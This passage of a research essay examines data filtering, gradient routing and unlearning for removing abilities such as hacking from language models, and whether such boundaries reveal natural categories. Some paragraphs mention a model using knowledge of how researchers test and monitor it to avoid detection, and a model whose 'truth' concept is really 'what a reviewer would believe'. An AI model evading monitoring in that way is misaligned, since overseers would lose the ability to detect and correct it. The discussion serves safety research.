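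This may be partly because the filter came too late. Moonshot removed data from the later stages of training, and K3 may already have learned a lot about security in pretraining. But K3 solved only a third of the tasks, so the later training must have added a great deal even without the security data. It may have taught the model new skills, or taught it to use security knowledge it already had. The test also supplied the source code and a hint, so the model didn't have to remember much about any particular flaw.

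General coding practice could plausibly explain much of the gain. Finding an exploitable flaw means reading unfamiliar code, tracing how data moves through it and trying things until something works, and ordinary programmers do the same when they fix bugs. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) shows that such skills can transfer to new tasks. Its coding agents trained on artificial exercises, such as finding the function that matches a description, and then did better on real tasks absent from their training. They gained 25.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. Surge AI, which sells training data, reports that a model got better at software engineering after practising office work that involved no coding. Neither result concerns hacking, but both make it less surprising that the skill survived the removal of security data.

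Maier explains that Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push the limits of what any available model can do, not to make the model bad at hacking, and Moonshot argues that defenders also benefit from open models, for instance when they check old software for flaws. The filter made a difference by that standard, because it lowered K3.1 Pro's score on Moonshot's test from above to below the 85.7% scored by V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For someone defending a hospital's computers, however, an attacker's success rate matters more than how one model ranks against another.

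### What other developers disclose

Moonshot's comparison is unusual because it shows what the same kind of model could do with and without the filter. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details about what they removed, how much, or how they checked the effect. Without such details, readers can infer very little about what a model can do from a developer's statement that it filtered the data, because Moonshot's figures show that removing a subject's data can leave most of an ability in place.

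Kyle O'Brien, who led that study, has since become more pessimistic. In autumn 2026, O'Brien argued that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can supply the missing material through fine-tuning or in the prompt. Aggressive filtering might work for a while, but O'Brien expects it to fail as models become more capable. A robust safeguard would have to stop a downloaded model from learning the material or reasoning about it, and O'Brien thinks this requires new science rather than more of the existing techniques.

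The original study had already reported both weaknesses, so O'Brien's view has mainly changed in emphasis. O'Brien now thinks the study should have focused more on how filtering fails. O'Brien also regrets the argument that a model with a search engine adds little for a person who could search alone, and blames it on thinking of models as chatbots. Coding agents help experienced programmers a great deal, even though they already know how to program, because the agents do the work. Similarly, an agent that has to look up the biology could still plan experiments, write the analysis software and find mistakes.

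This is a strong argument against relying on filtering alone, but filtering is still useful. A model that has to look everything up depends on finding good sources, and a novice who can't tell good sources from bad ones is a different threat from a determined expert. O'Brien's pessimism is specifically about open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can combine filtering with monitoring and restrict what the model retrieves.

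### Facts, skills and tendencies

A simple calculation shows why filtering might work better for facts than for skills. Suppose N documents help to teach an ability, a share s of them belong to the subject that the developers label, and the filter catches a share r of those. The number of useful documents left is

N(1 − sr)

For an obscure fact, s is close to 1, because nearly every document that teaches it is about the subject. A filter that catches 98% of those documents leaves only 2%. For a skill such as finding flaws in code, s might be 0.2, with the rest of the teaching coming from ordinary programming text, so even a perfect filter would leave 80%. These values are illustrative, but better classifiers, which raise r, can't make up for a low s.

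The same distinction applies to the experiments on gradient routing. Roland and colleagues showed that deleting a module made their model worse at predicting cybersecurity text. They didn't test whether it also made the model worse at breaking into software, and a model could lose the vocabulary of the field while keeping most of the skill.

Most abilities mix facts with skills. Making a pathogen more dangerous takes specific facts, general laboratory reasoning and manual experience that a text model may never acquire. A filter can prevent misuse without removing every part of an ability, as long as it removes something essential that the user can't get elsewhere.

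Behavioural tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes, seem even harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which researchers filtered toxic and harmful text from the pretraining data and then gave the models safety training. Some of these models were easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. The researchers suggested that a model sometimes needs to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of tendencies, which don't depend on precise information, but not of facts.

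Rathi and Radford offer a related explanation. Medical words stand out to a model trained without medical text because they are unfamiliar. But insults consist mostly of ordinary words, which a model trained without toxic text has still seen in harmless sentences. It therefore lacks a clear signal for telling insults from harmless text.

A tendency might even pass from one model to another through text that has nothing to do with it, which researchers call subliminal learning. Some mathematics shows how this could happen. Suppose a teacher model differs from a student model only by a small change Δ in its weights, and this change gives the teacher some tendency. The student now trains to reproduce the teacher's outputs on an unrelated subject. If J is the matrix of slopes that shows how those outputs respond to each weight, the outputs of the two models differ by about JΔ. With a squared-error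 loss, one training step changes the student's weights by

ηJᵀJΔ

The component of this step in the direction of the teacher is proportional to

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the text is about, a small step therefore moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it equally far along in that direction. This doesn't guarantee that the tendency comes across, because the student may copy other parts of the change. The calculation also assumes that the two models started from the same weights, so it gives no reason to expect the effect between unrelated models. But where the effect does occur, a topic filter has nothing to catch, and s in the earlier formula is effectively zero.

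Despite these difficulties, Rathi and Radford expect filtering to help with tendencies too. They suggest removing stories about AI systems that turn against people, which models might learn to imitate, and information about how researchers test and monitor models, which a model could use to avoid detection. The second proposal looks more promising, because the details of a particular test are facts that appear in a limited number of documents. Removing stories about AI would still leave the many other stories of betrayal in literature, and a model could learn the same pattern from those.

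## Whether an enforceable boundary shows a natural category

It is tempting to read the filtering and routing experiments as evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The reasoning would go like this:

1. Training can make a model respect a human category such as "medicine".
2. Training could do this only if the category matched structure that the model finds in the data anyway.
3. The category is therefore natural.

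The experiments support the opening claim fairly well, at least for factual knowledge. Skills are harder to contain, as the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. The argument's weak point is the claim that training can enforce only categories that match existing structure. Researchers can test this claim by trying to enforce categories that nobody thinks are natural.

### Filtering works on any set of documents

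We don't need a new experiment to show that filtering can enforce an arbitrary boundary. If developers remove any set of documents, even a random million, the model lacks whatever facts appeared only in those documents.

One could object that respecting a category means more than lacking certain facts. A model that knows no medicine also does badly on new medical documents that were never in the corpus. Removing a random million documents doesn't have this effect, because new documents picked at random resemble the ones that stayed in. So the premise is partly right, since a model becomes ignorant of a whole domain only if the documents in F share something that the rest of the corpus lacks.

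But an arbitrary set of topics can also meet that standard. Suppose F contains every document about malaria, castles or tennis. The filtered model will do badly on new documents about any of the three, yet nobody would call them a natural category. The filtering results don't rule out that "medicine" is a similar bundle of separate topics, such as anatomy, drugs and surgery.

Gradient routing does need experiments, because the network trains on the forbidden text.

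### Splitting ten digits into two groups

Cloud and colleagues ran such an experiment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then redraws the image from it. The code had 32 numbers, and they wanted the top 16 to encode only the digits 0 to 4 and the bottom 16 only 5 to 9.

This division is unrelated to how the digits look. A 3 looks more like an 8, which is in the other group, than like a 1, which is in the same group. Ordinary training doesn't separate the groups either, so a network trained on one group can also reconstruct digits from the other.

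For each image, gradient routing let the reconstruction error change only the half of the code assigned to that digit. Cloud and colleagues also added two penalties to the loss:

loss = reconstruction error + 0.003 × (sum of the absolute values in the code) + 0.1 × (correlation between the two halves)

To check the result, they trained an extra decoder on each half alone, without letting it influence the code. If this decoder can't redraw a digit, that half of the code holds little usable information about it. These are the errors for the bottom half, averaged over 20 runs:

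| Training | Error on 0 to 4 | Error on 5 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on all digits | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary, on 5 to 9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing, on all digits | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing without penalties, one main decoder | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing without penalties, a main decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Routing with both penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |

With routing and penalties together, the bottom half of the code was as good as an ordinary code for the digits 5 to 9. It was nearly useless for 0 to 4, where the decoder drew almost the same blur every time. Neither routing nor the penalties produced this result alone.

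The penalty on the code's size probably matters because the strokes that make up a 9 also help to draw a 4. Routing stops the bottom half of the code from learning to draw 4s, but the bottom half still responds to them. The penalty applies to the whole code on every image, so on a 4 the bottom half is trained only by the penalty, which pushes it toward zero. The labels determine which half shrinks toward zero, so the split doesn't have to exist in the data beforehand.

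Cloud and colleagues call the separation of digits "unnatural" and say this is why it required heavy penalties and a specific setup. Most of the other groupings they tried gave similar numbers, though the redrawn images looked less cleanly separated. They also split the code into ten parts, one for each digit.

Cloud and colleagues then repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. They routed classes 0 to 49 to one half of a classifier's internal channels and classes 50 to 99 to the other. The classes are numbered alphabetically, so lions and maple trees were in one group, and tigers and oaks in the other. The network again separated the two groups, but its accuracy dropped significantly. Brief checks suggested that the routing, not the penalty, caused the drop. They didn't try a more sensible split, such as living things against objects, so it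 is unclear whether accuracy dropped because the boundary was arbitrary or would have dropped with any boundary.

These results count heavily against the premise, but each group was still made up of recognisable kinds of things. All 5s look alike, even if 5s and 6s have no special connection, so the network never had to isolate a set whose members had nothing in common.

### Removing story topics in alphabetical order

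Roland and colleagues tested their modular method, GRAM, on two million synthetic children's stories sorted into 48 topics. They gave a removable module to each of the first four topics in alphabetical order and trained a 26-million-parameter model. The compute ratios below are averages over five versions of the model: four that each keep one of these topics and one that keeps none. A ratio of 1 matches an ordinary model.

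| Method | Other stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt (post-hoc unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The topics were chosen alphabetically, so nobody picked them for looking easy to separate. One topic, "A Deadline or Time Limit", is a plot device that could appear in a story about almost anything. Removing it still worked about as well with GRAM as with filtering (ratios of 0.61 and 0.65, respectively).

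Roland and colleagues then increased the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, still in alphabetical order, and resampled the stories so that these topics always made up a fifth of the training text. The ratio stayed at about 0.88 for other stories and 0.89 to 0.91 for the topics they kept. For removed topics it was 0.65 to 0.74, or 0.71 to 0.84 after fine-tuning. Removal became slightly less effective as the number of topics grew, which they attributed to having less text for each topic.

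When all 20 modules are deleted, the boundary surrounds the first 20 topics in alphabetical order, which is an arbitrary category. But each module had its own coherent topic, so this category is the same kind of bundle as the digits. The experiment shows that training can enforce a boundary around any collection of recognisable topics, but not how well a single module would handle stories that have nothing in common.

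### Isolating unrelated documents

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, come closer to that case. They studied text that a model memorises because it appears many times in the corpus. In one experiment they repeated some children's stories in the training data and used gradient masking to confine what the model learned from them to designated neurons. All the stories came from the same collection, so no topic set the repeated ones apart.

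The masked model predicted new stories much worse than an ordinary model did, and deleting the designated neurons made its predictions even worse. Ghosal and colleagues give two reasons. The general part of the network never learned from the repeated stories, so it missed the useful information about English they contained. It also came to depend on the designated neurons during training, even though those neurons had learned from different text.

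Despite this result, training can enforce a boundary around an arbitrary set with little harm to the model. The same paper describes a method that gives each repeated document its own small group of neurons, which are active only for that document, and lets the shared neurons learn from everything. The shared neurons retain what the documents have in common, but other text keeps overwriting the details of any one document there. Those details last only in the document's own neurons, which other text doesn't overwrite. In models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, deleting these neurons closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated stories and new ones, and the models predicted new text as well as an ordinary model did.

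The later experiment that assigned random neurons to each Wikipedia article had a similar result. In both cases, a boundary can surround a single document, and a document's identity number is an arbitrary label rather than a natural concept. Training can therefore enforce categories that aren't natural, through routing as well as filtering.

### Unlearning depends on how the text presents the facts

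Research on post-hoc unlearning shows that how easily a method removes a fact depends a good deal on how the training text presented that fact. This is one reason to be careful with the weaker claim that natural categories are easier to remove.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on facts about invented people, such as who someone's father is. They kept the facts the same and varied the text. In one version each fact had a short text of its own, and in another each paragraph wove several facts together. They then tried to remove some facts and keep the others, using gradient ascent and a method called task vectors. The second method trains a copy of the model until it overfits the unwanted facts, then subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original:

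θ_new = θ − α(θ_overfit − θ)

Wu and colleagues scored each attempt by how much of the other knowledge survived as the unwanted facts disappeared. A score of 0.5 means that both disappeared at the same rate, so the method wasn't selective. Scores were generally around 0.6 or higher when each fact had its own text, but nearly all fell to about 0.5 when the same facts shared paragraphs, even though the choice of what to remove hadn't changed.

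Unlearning worked better when the unwanted facts filled whole paragraphs, but this comparison is ambiguous because those facts may also form a more natural category. A paragraph in this data might be one person's biography, and "everything about this person" is a more natural category than one fact from each of many people. Wu and colleagues then kept the paragraphs and the unwanted facts the same but gave each fact its own sentence, which made unlearning substantially more effective. Only the wording could account for this difference, since the category hadn't changed.

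The unwanted facts were also harder to remove when they were described in three different ways, and easier to remove when the other facts were. All these results concern knowledge the models gained in fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether they hold for pretraining.

Medical facts mostly appear in documents that contain other medical facts. If medicine is easier to remove from a model than an arbitrary set of facts, this grouping could be the reason. The grouping might be a sign that the category is natural, since people put together things that belong together. But publishers also group things for commercial and historical reasons, and those groupings would affect the model in the same way.

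### What an arbitrary boundary costs

Even if training can enforce any boundary, natural ones might be easier to enforce. They might also need fewer labels, because of absorption, or do less damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects. There is some evidence on how hard different boundaries are to enforce, mostly from researchers who had other goals.

*Branch-Train-Merge* (2022), a study of how to train several small models instead of a single large one, comes closest to a controlled comparison. It divided a corpus by source into eight parts, one of which was Reddit, trained a separate expert model on each part, and combined their predictions. As a control, it pooled the same text and divided it into eight parts at random. With experts of 1.3 billion parameters, average perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) was 14.6 for the division by source, about 16.3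 for a single ordinary model, and 18.9 for the random division.

*Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) also found that experts trained on random parts of a corpus did worse than a single ordinary model, and that the gap grew with the number of parts. It then compared human categories with clusters an algorithm found from word frequencies. For scientific papers, the two matched only partly. Political science papers mostly fell into one cluster, while physics and computer science papers were spread over several. In a separate test on a more varied corpus, experts trained on the algorithm's clusters did slightly better than those trained on the human categories.

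Other clusters of web pages also match human topics only in part. *Organize the Web* (2025) measured the agreement on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Clusters scored 0.46 against human topic labels and 0.13 against labels for format, such as whether a page is a tutorial or a forum thread. Format is also a human category, so a division that people use doesn't necessarily stand out in this kind of analysis.

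I take these studies as moderate evidence that some divisions of text suit language models much better than others, and that human subjects are among the better ones but not the best. However, the studies measure how useful a division is for prediction, not how well developers can enforce it. *Branch-Train-Merge* did find that, in small models, removing the expert for a source raised perplexity on text from that source by 9.4 on average, but it doesn't report the same test for the random parts.

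Image classifiers provide a comparison that involves actual removal. *CoUn* (2025) reports that forgetting a whole class, such as trucks, is easy because training the network further on the other images is nearly enough. Forgetting a random tenth of the images is harder, which the paper attributes to greater entanglement with the images that remain. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) also identifies entanglement as one of two main factors that affect difficulty. The other is how thoroughly the network has memorised the examples.

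The two tasks differ in what counts as success, which weakens this result's apparent support for natural categories. Forgetting is judged against a network retrained without the forgotten images. A network retrained without trucks can't recognise trucks, so forgetting them means removing an ability. A network retrained without a random tenth of the images still recognises most of that tenth, because it has seen many similar ones, so forgetting them means removing only the faint traces of particular photographs. That would be more delicate even if naturalness made no difference.

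### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies compares a natural category with an arbitrary one while holding everything else fixed. Research on probes has dealt with a similar problem. A probe can succeed because the model represents a property or because the probe itself learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore trained each probe a second time on arbitrary labels and defined

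selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their labels were random, but a given word always had the same one, so the probe had something to learn. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity suggests that the model really represents the property, while low selectivity is inconclusive.

A control for knowledge boundaries should likewise be arbitrary but learnable. Suppose a corpus contains medicine and history, and researchers divide each into two parts of equal size: infectious disease and surgery, ancient history and modern history. They could then train the same model, with removable modules of the same size, on four forget domains:

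- The natural set consists of infectious disease and surgery, which together make up medicine.
- The mixed set consists of infectious disease and ancient history. It is the same size as the natural set and also has two recognisable parts, but its boundary cuts through both subjects.
- The unnamed set is a cluster of the same size that an algorithm finds and that people have no word for.
- The random set is a random half of the documents.

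Comparing the natural and mixed sets would be the core of the experiment, and the researchers would need four measurements:

- **Enforcement.** How close does the model come to one trained on filtered data, before and after fine-tuning? For the random set, this has to be a test of individual facts, since new documents picked at random are no different from the retained ones.
- **Cost.** How much worse does the model get at the retain domain than a filtered model?
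- **Spill-over.** How much of the damage falls on the nearest retained subject? For the mixed set, that would include surgery and modern history.
- **Absorption.** If only the documents on infectious disease have labels, which unlabelled documents does the network also learn in the removable part?

The absorption test seems the most informative. If the network represents medicine as a unit, then labeling only infectious disease should move knowledge of surgery into the removable part much more than knowledge of ancient history. The labels would be identical in both comparisons, so they couldn't explain the difference. By analogy with selectivity, the score would be leakage for ancient history minus leakage for surgery. General differences between medical and historical writing could still produce a gap, so researchers should also run the test in reverse, with labels only on ancient history.

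| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The natural and mixed sets do equally well on every measure | Training enforces whatever the labels mark, and success says nothing about naturalness |
| The natural set does better than the mixed set, and the unnamed set does about as well as the natural one | Networks follow divisions in the text, and medicine is one of them, but so are divisions that people haven't named |
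| Unnamed sets regularly do better than human categories | Networks divide text along lines of their own, which counts against the claim that their concepts are human ones |
| The natural set does better than both | Human categories have an advantage, at least in text that humans wrote |

The second result would be compatible with the hypothesis, which doesn't require every natural concept to have a name. I expect a result between the second and third, given how the clusters compared with human categories in the studies of expert models.

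Researchers would need to test more than one subject, because a single one, such as medicine or history, might be unusual. They would also want several different mixed sets, because a trained model's activations could accidentally help with any one of them. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found such an effect using a control task with arbitrary labels, of the kind that Hewitt and Liang proposed. Accuracy fell substantially when the probe was applied to a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so the trained model's activations had been helping with a task that was supposed to be unrelated to them.

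Repeating the experiment with different kinds of network would test the hypothesis's boldest claim, that minds converge on the same categories. If they do, the same categories should be easy to enforce in every kind of network.

A first version would be easy to run because the story models have only 26 million parameters and the stories already have labels. Researchers could keep the same four topics but assign the stories to the four modules at random instead of by topic. Deleting one module should then have little effect on any topic, because the other three would have learned it too. It would be more interesting to compare deleting all four of these modules with deleting four modules that were each assigned one topic.

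### When unlearning fails

Even if developers can't cleanly remove biology from a finished model, the model may still have a natural category of biology. Critics could argue that this failure disproves the hypothesis, but their argument would have the same kind of gap as the opposite one. It assumes that a model with a natural concept stores the related knowledge in a separate place.

A layer with two neurons is enough to show that it needn't. Suppose the layer represents two concepts with strengths a and b, and the neurons have the values

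h₁ = (a + b)/√2, h₂ = (a − b)/√2

The later layers can recover both concepts exactly, since a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The concepts are as distinct as they could be. But if the first neuron is deleted, the later layers compute (a − b)/2 instead of a, and (b − a)/2 instead of b. Deleting either neuron therefore damages both concepts.

In this example one could still remove *a* alone by working with combinations of neurons. But real networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition. The directions that represent the concepts then can't all be at right angles, so removing one concept disturbs others. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) makes this point about methods that try to find and edit the parameters responsible for a behaviour. These methods depend on the parameters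 forming cleanly separable groups, which is hard to reconcile with superposition.

The training rule may also favour entangled storage. Ghosal and colleagues studied a simplified linear network that could memorise a text either by reusing the features it already had for general language or by using separate ones. They proved that, under some assumptions, gradient descent doesn't reach the solution that uses separate features.

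They also found that the least natural text was the easiest to remove. They trained models on 100 ordinary children's stories, each repeated 128 times, and compared these with stories to which they had attached random strings of tokens. Deleting the neurons most responsible for the memorised text damaged the model's general ability more with the ordinary stories than with the random strings, presumably because ordinary stories use the same features as other English text. Failed removal can therefore be a sign that something fits very well with the rest of what a model has learned, which is nearly the reverse of what the critics' argument assumes.

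The difficulty of unlearning also depends on the standard of success. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) derives a lower bound which implies that unlearning gets harder as the comparison with a retrained model becomes stricter, and as the retrained model depends more on the data that stays. Neither factor measures whether the category is natural. Wu and colleagues also made unlearning fail or succeed by rewriting paragraphs, without changing which concepts were natural.

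There is also some evidence of separation in ordinary models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the 0.1% of neurons that contributed most to each of four domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Disabling a domain's neurons produced a consistent modular pattern across three methods. This is compatible with failed unlearning, because a model can rely on particular neurons to perform well in a domain and still keep much of the knowledge elsewhere, where fine-tuning can recover it.

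Failed unlearning would count against the hypothesis if combined with other evidence, such as probes failing to detect the category or different networks dividing the same text in incompatible ways. So far, the probe evidence favors the hypothesis, since probes easily detect medicine in ordinary models.

### Finding concepts and building them in

The distinction matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because some alignment plans depend on finding human concepts in a trained model. For example, researchers would locate the model's concept of honesty, then monitor it or make the model act on it. These plans need the natural abstraction hypothesis, or something close to it, to be true of the concepts that matter for safety. If the model's nearest concept to "what is true" is "what a human reviewer would believe", the plan could go badly wrong without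 anyone noticing.

Successful filtering and routing are very weak evidence for such plans, because training can enforce boundaries that no model would have learned otherwise. Failed unlearning is similarly weak evidence against them. The relevant evidence comes from looking inside ordinary models, where a concept must be findable as well as present. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) tested methods that search a model's activations for knowledge without labels. On one dataset, these methods scored around chance, although a simple classifier trained with labels could solve the task. The information was present, but it apparently didn't stand out enough for the unsupervised methods to find it.

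Other plans impose structure during training, as GRAM does, so that developers can delete or monitor a chosen module. These plans can work with an unnatural category like "hazardous biology" if the labels are good enough and the tradeoffs are acceptable. Developers can also check the result before release by trying to fine-tune the knowledge back in. For safety, this is an advantage over trusting that a concept found in a model means what its human name suggests.

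The drawback is that somebody has to supply the labels. Labeling is feasible for virology papers but very difficult for honesty, because the same sentence can be honest from one speaker and a lie from another. The concepts that are easiest to impose are therefore mostly not the ones needed for plans that rely on finding concepts.

Researchers can also impose modules without deciding what goes in them. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model that had to route all the tokens in a document to experts from the same limited pool. They supplied no subject labels, and argue that fixed human domains introduce bias and restrict what a model can learn. Groups of experts still formed around subjects such as mathematics and code. When Wang and colleagues kept only the quarter of the experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared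 with 10 points for a standard model, whose experts had specialised in things like prepositions and punctuation.

This is better evidence for natural categories than any result with labels, because the network wasn't given the subjects. But the document boundaries were a strong hint, since people usually write a document about one subject. Wang and colleagues chose the experts for each subject using examples from human exam categories, so they didn't test whether the network's own groupings would match those categories. They also didn't test whether discarding a group of experts robustly removes its subject, which a knowledge boundary would require.

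Plans that impose structure also depend partly on the hypothesis. A developer can enforce almost any boundary if the labels are complete. But labels for a corpus of trillions of tokens will realistically be incomplete, so the method relies on absorption, which depends on the network grouping the unlabelled documents with the labelled ones. A developer would then need much better labels to remove an unnatural category than to remove Spanish.
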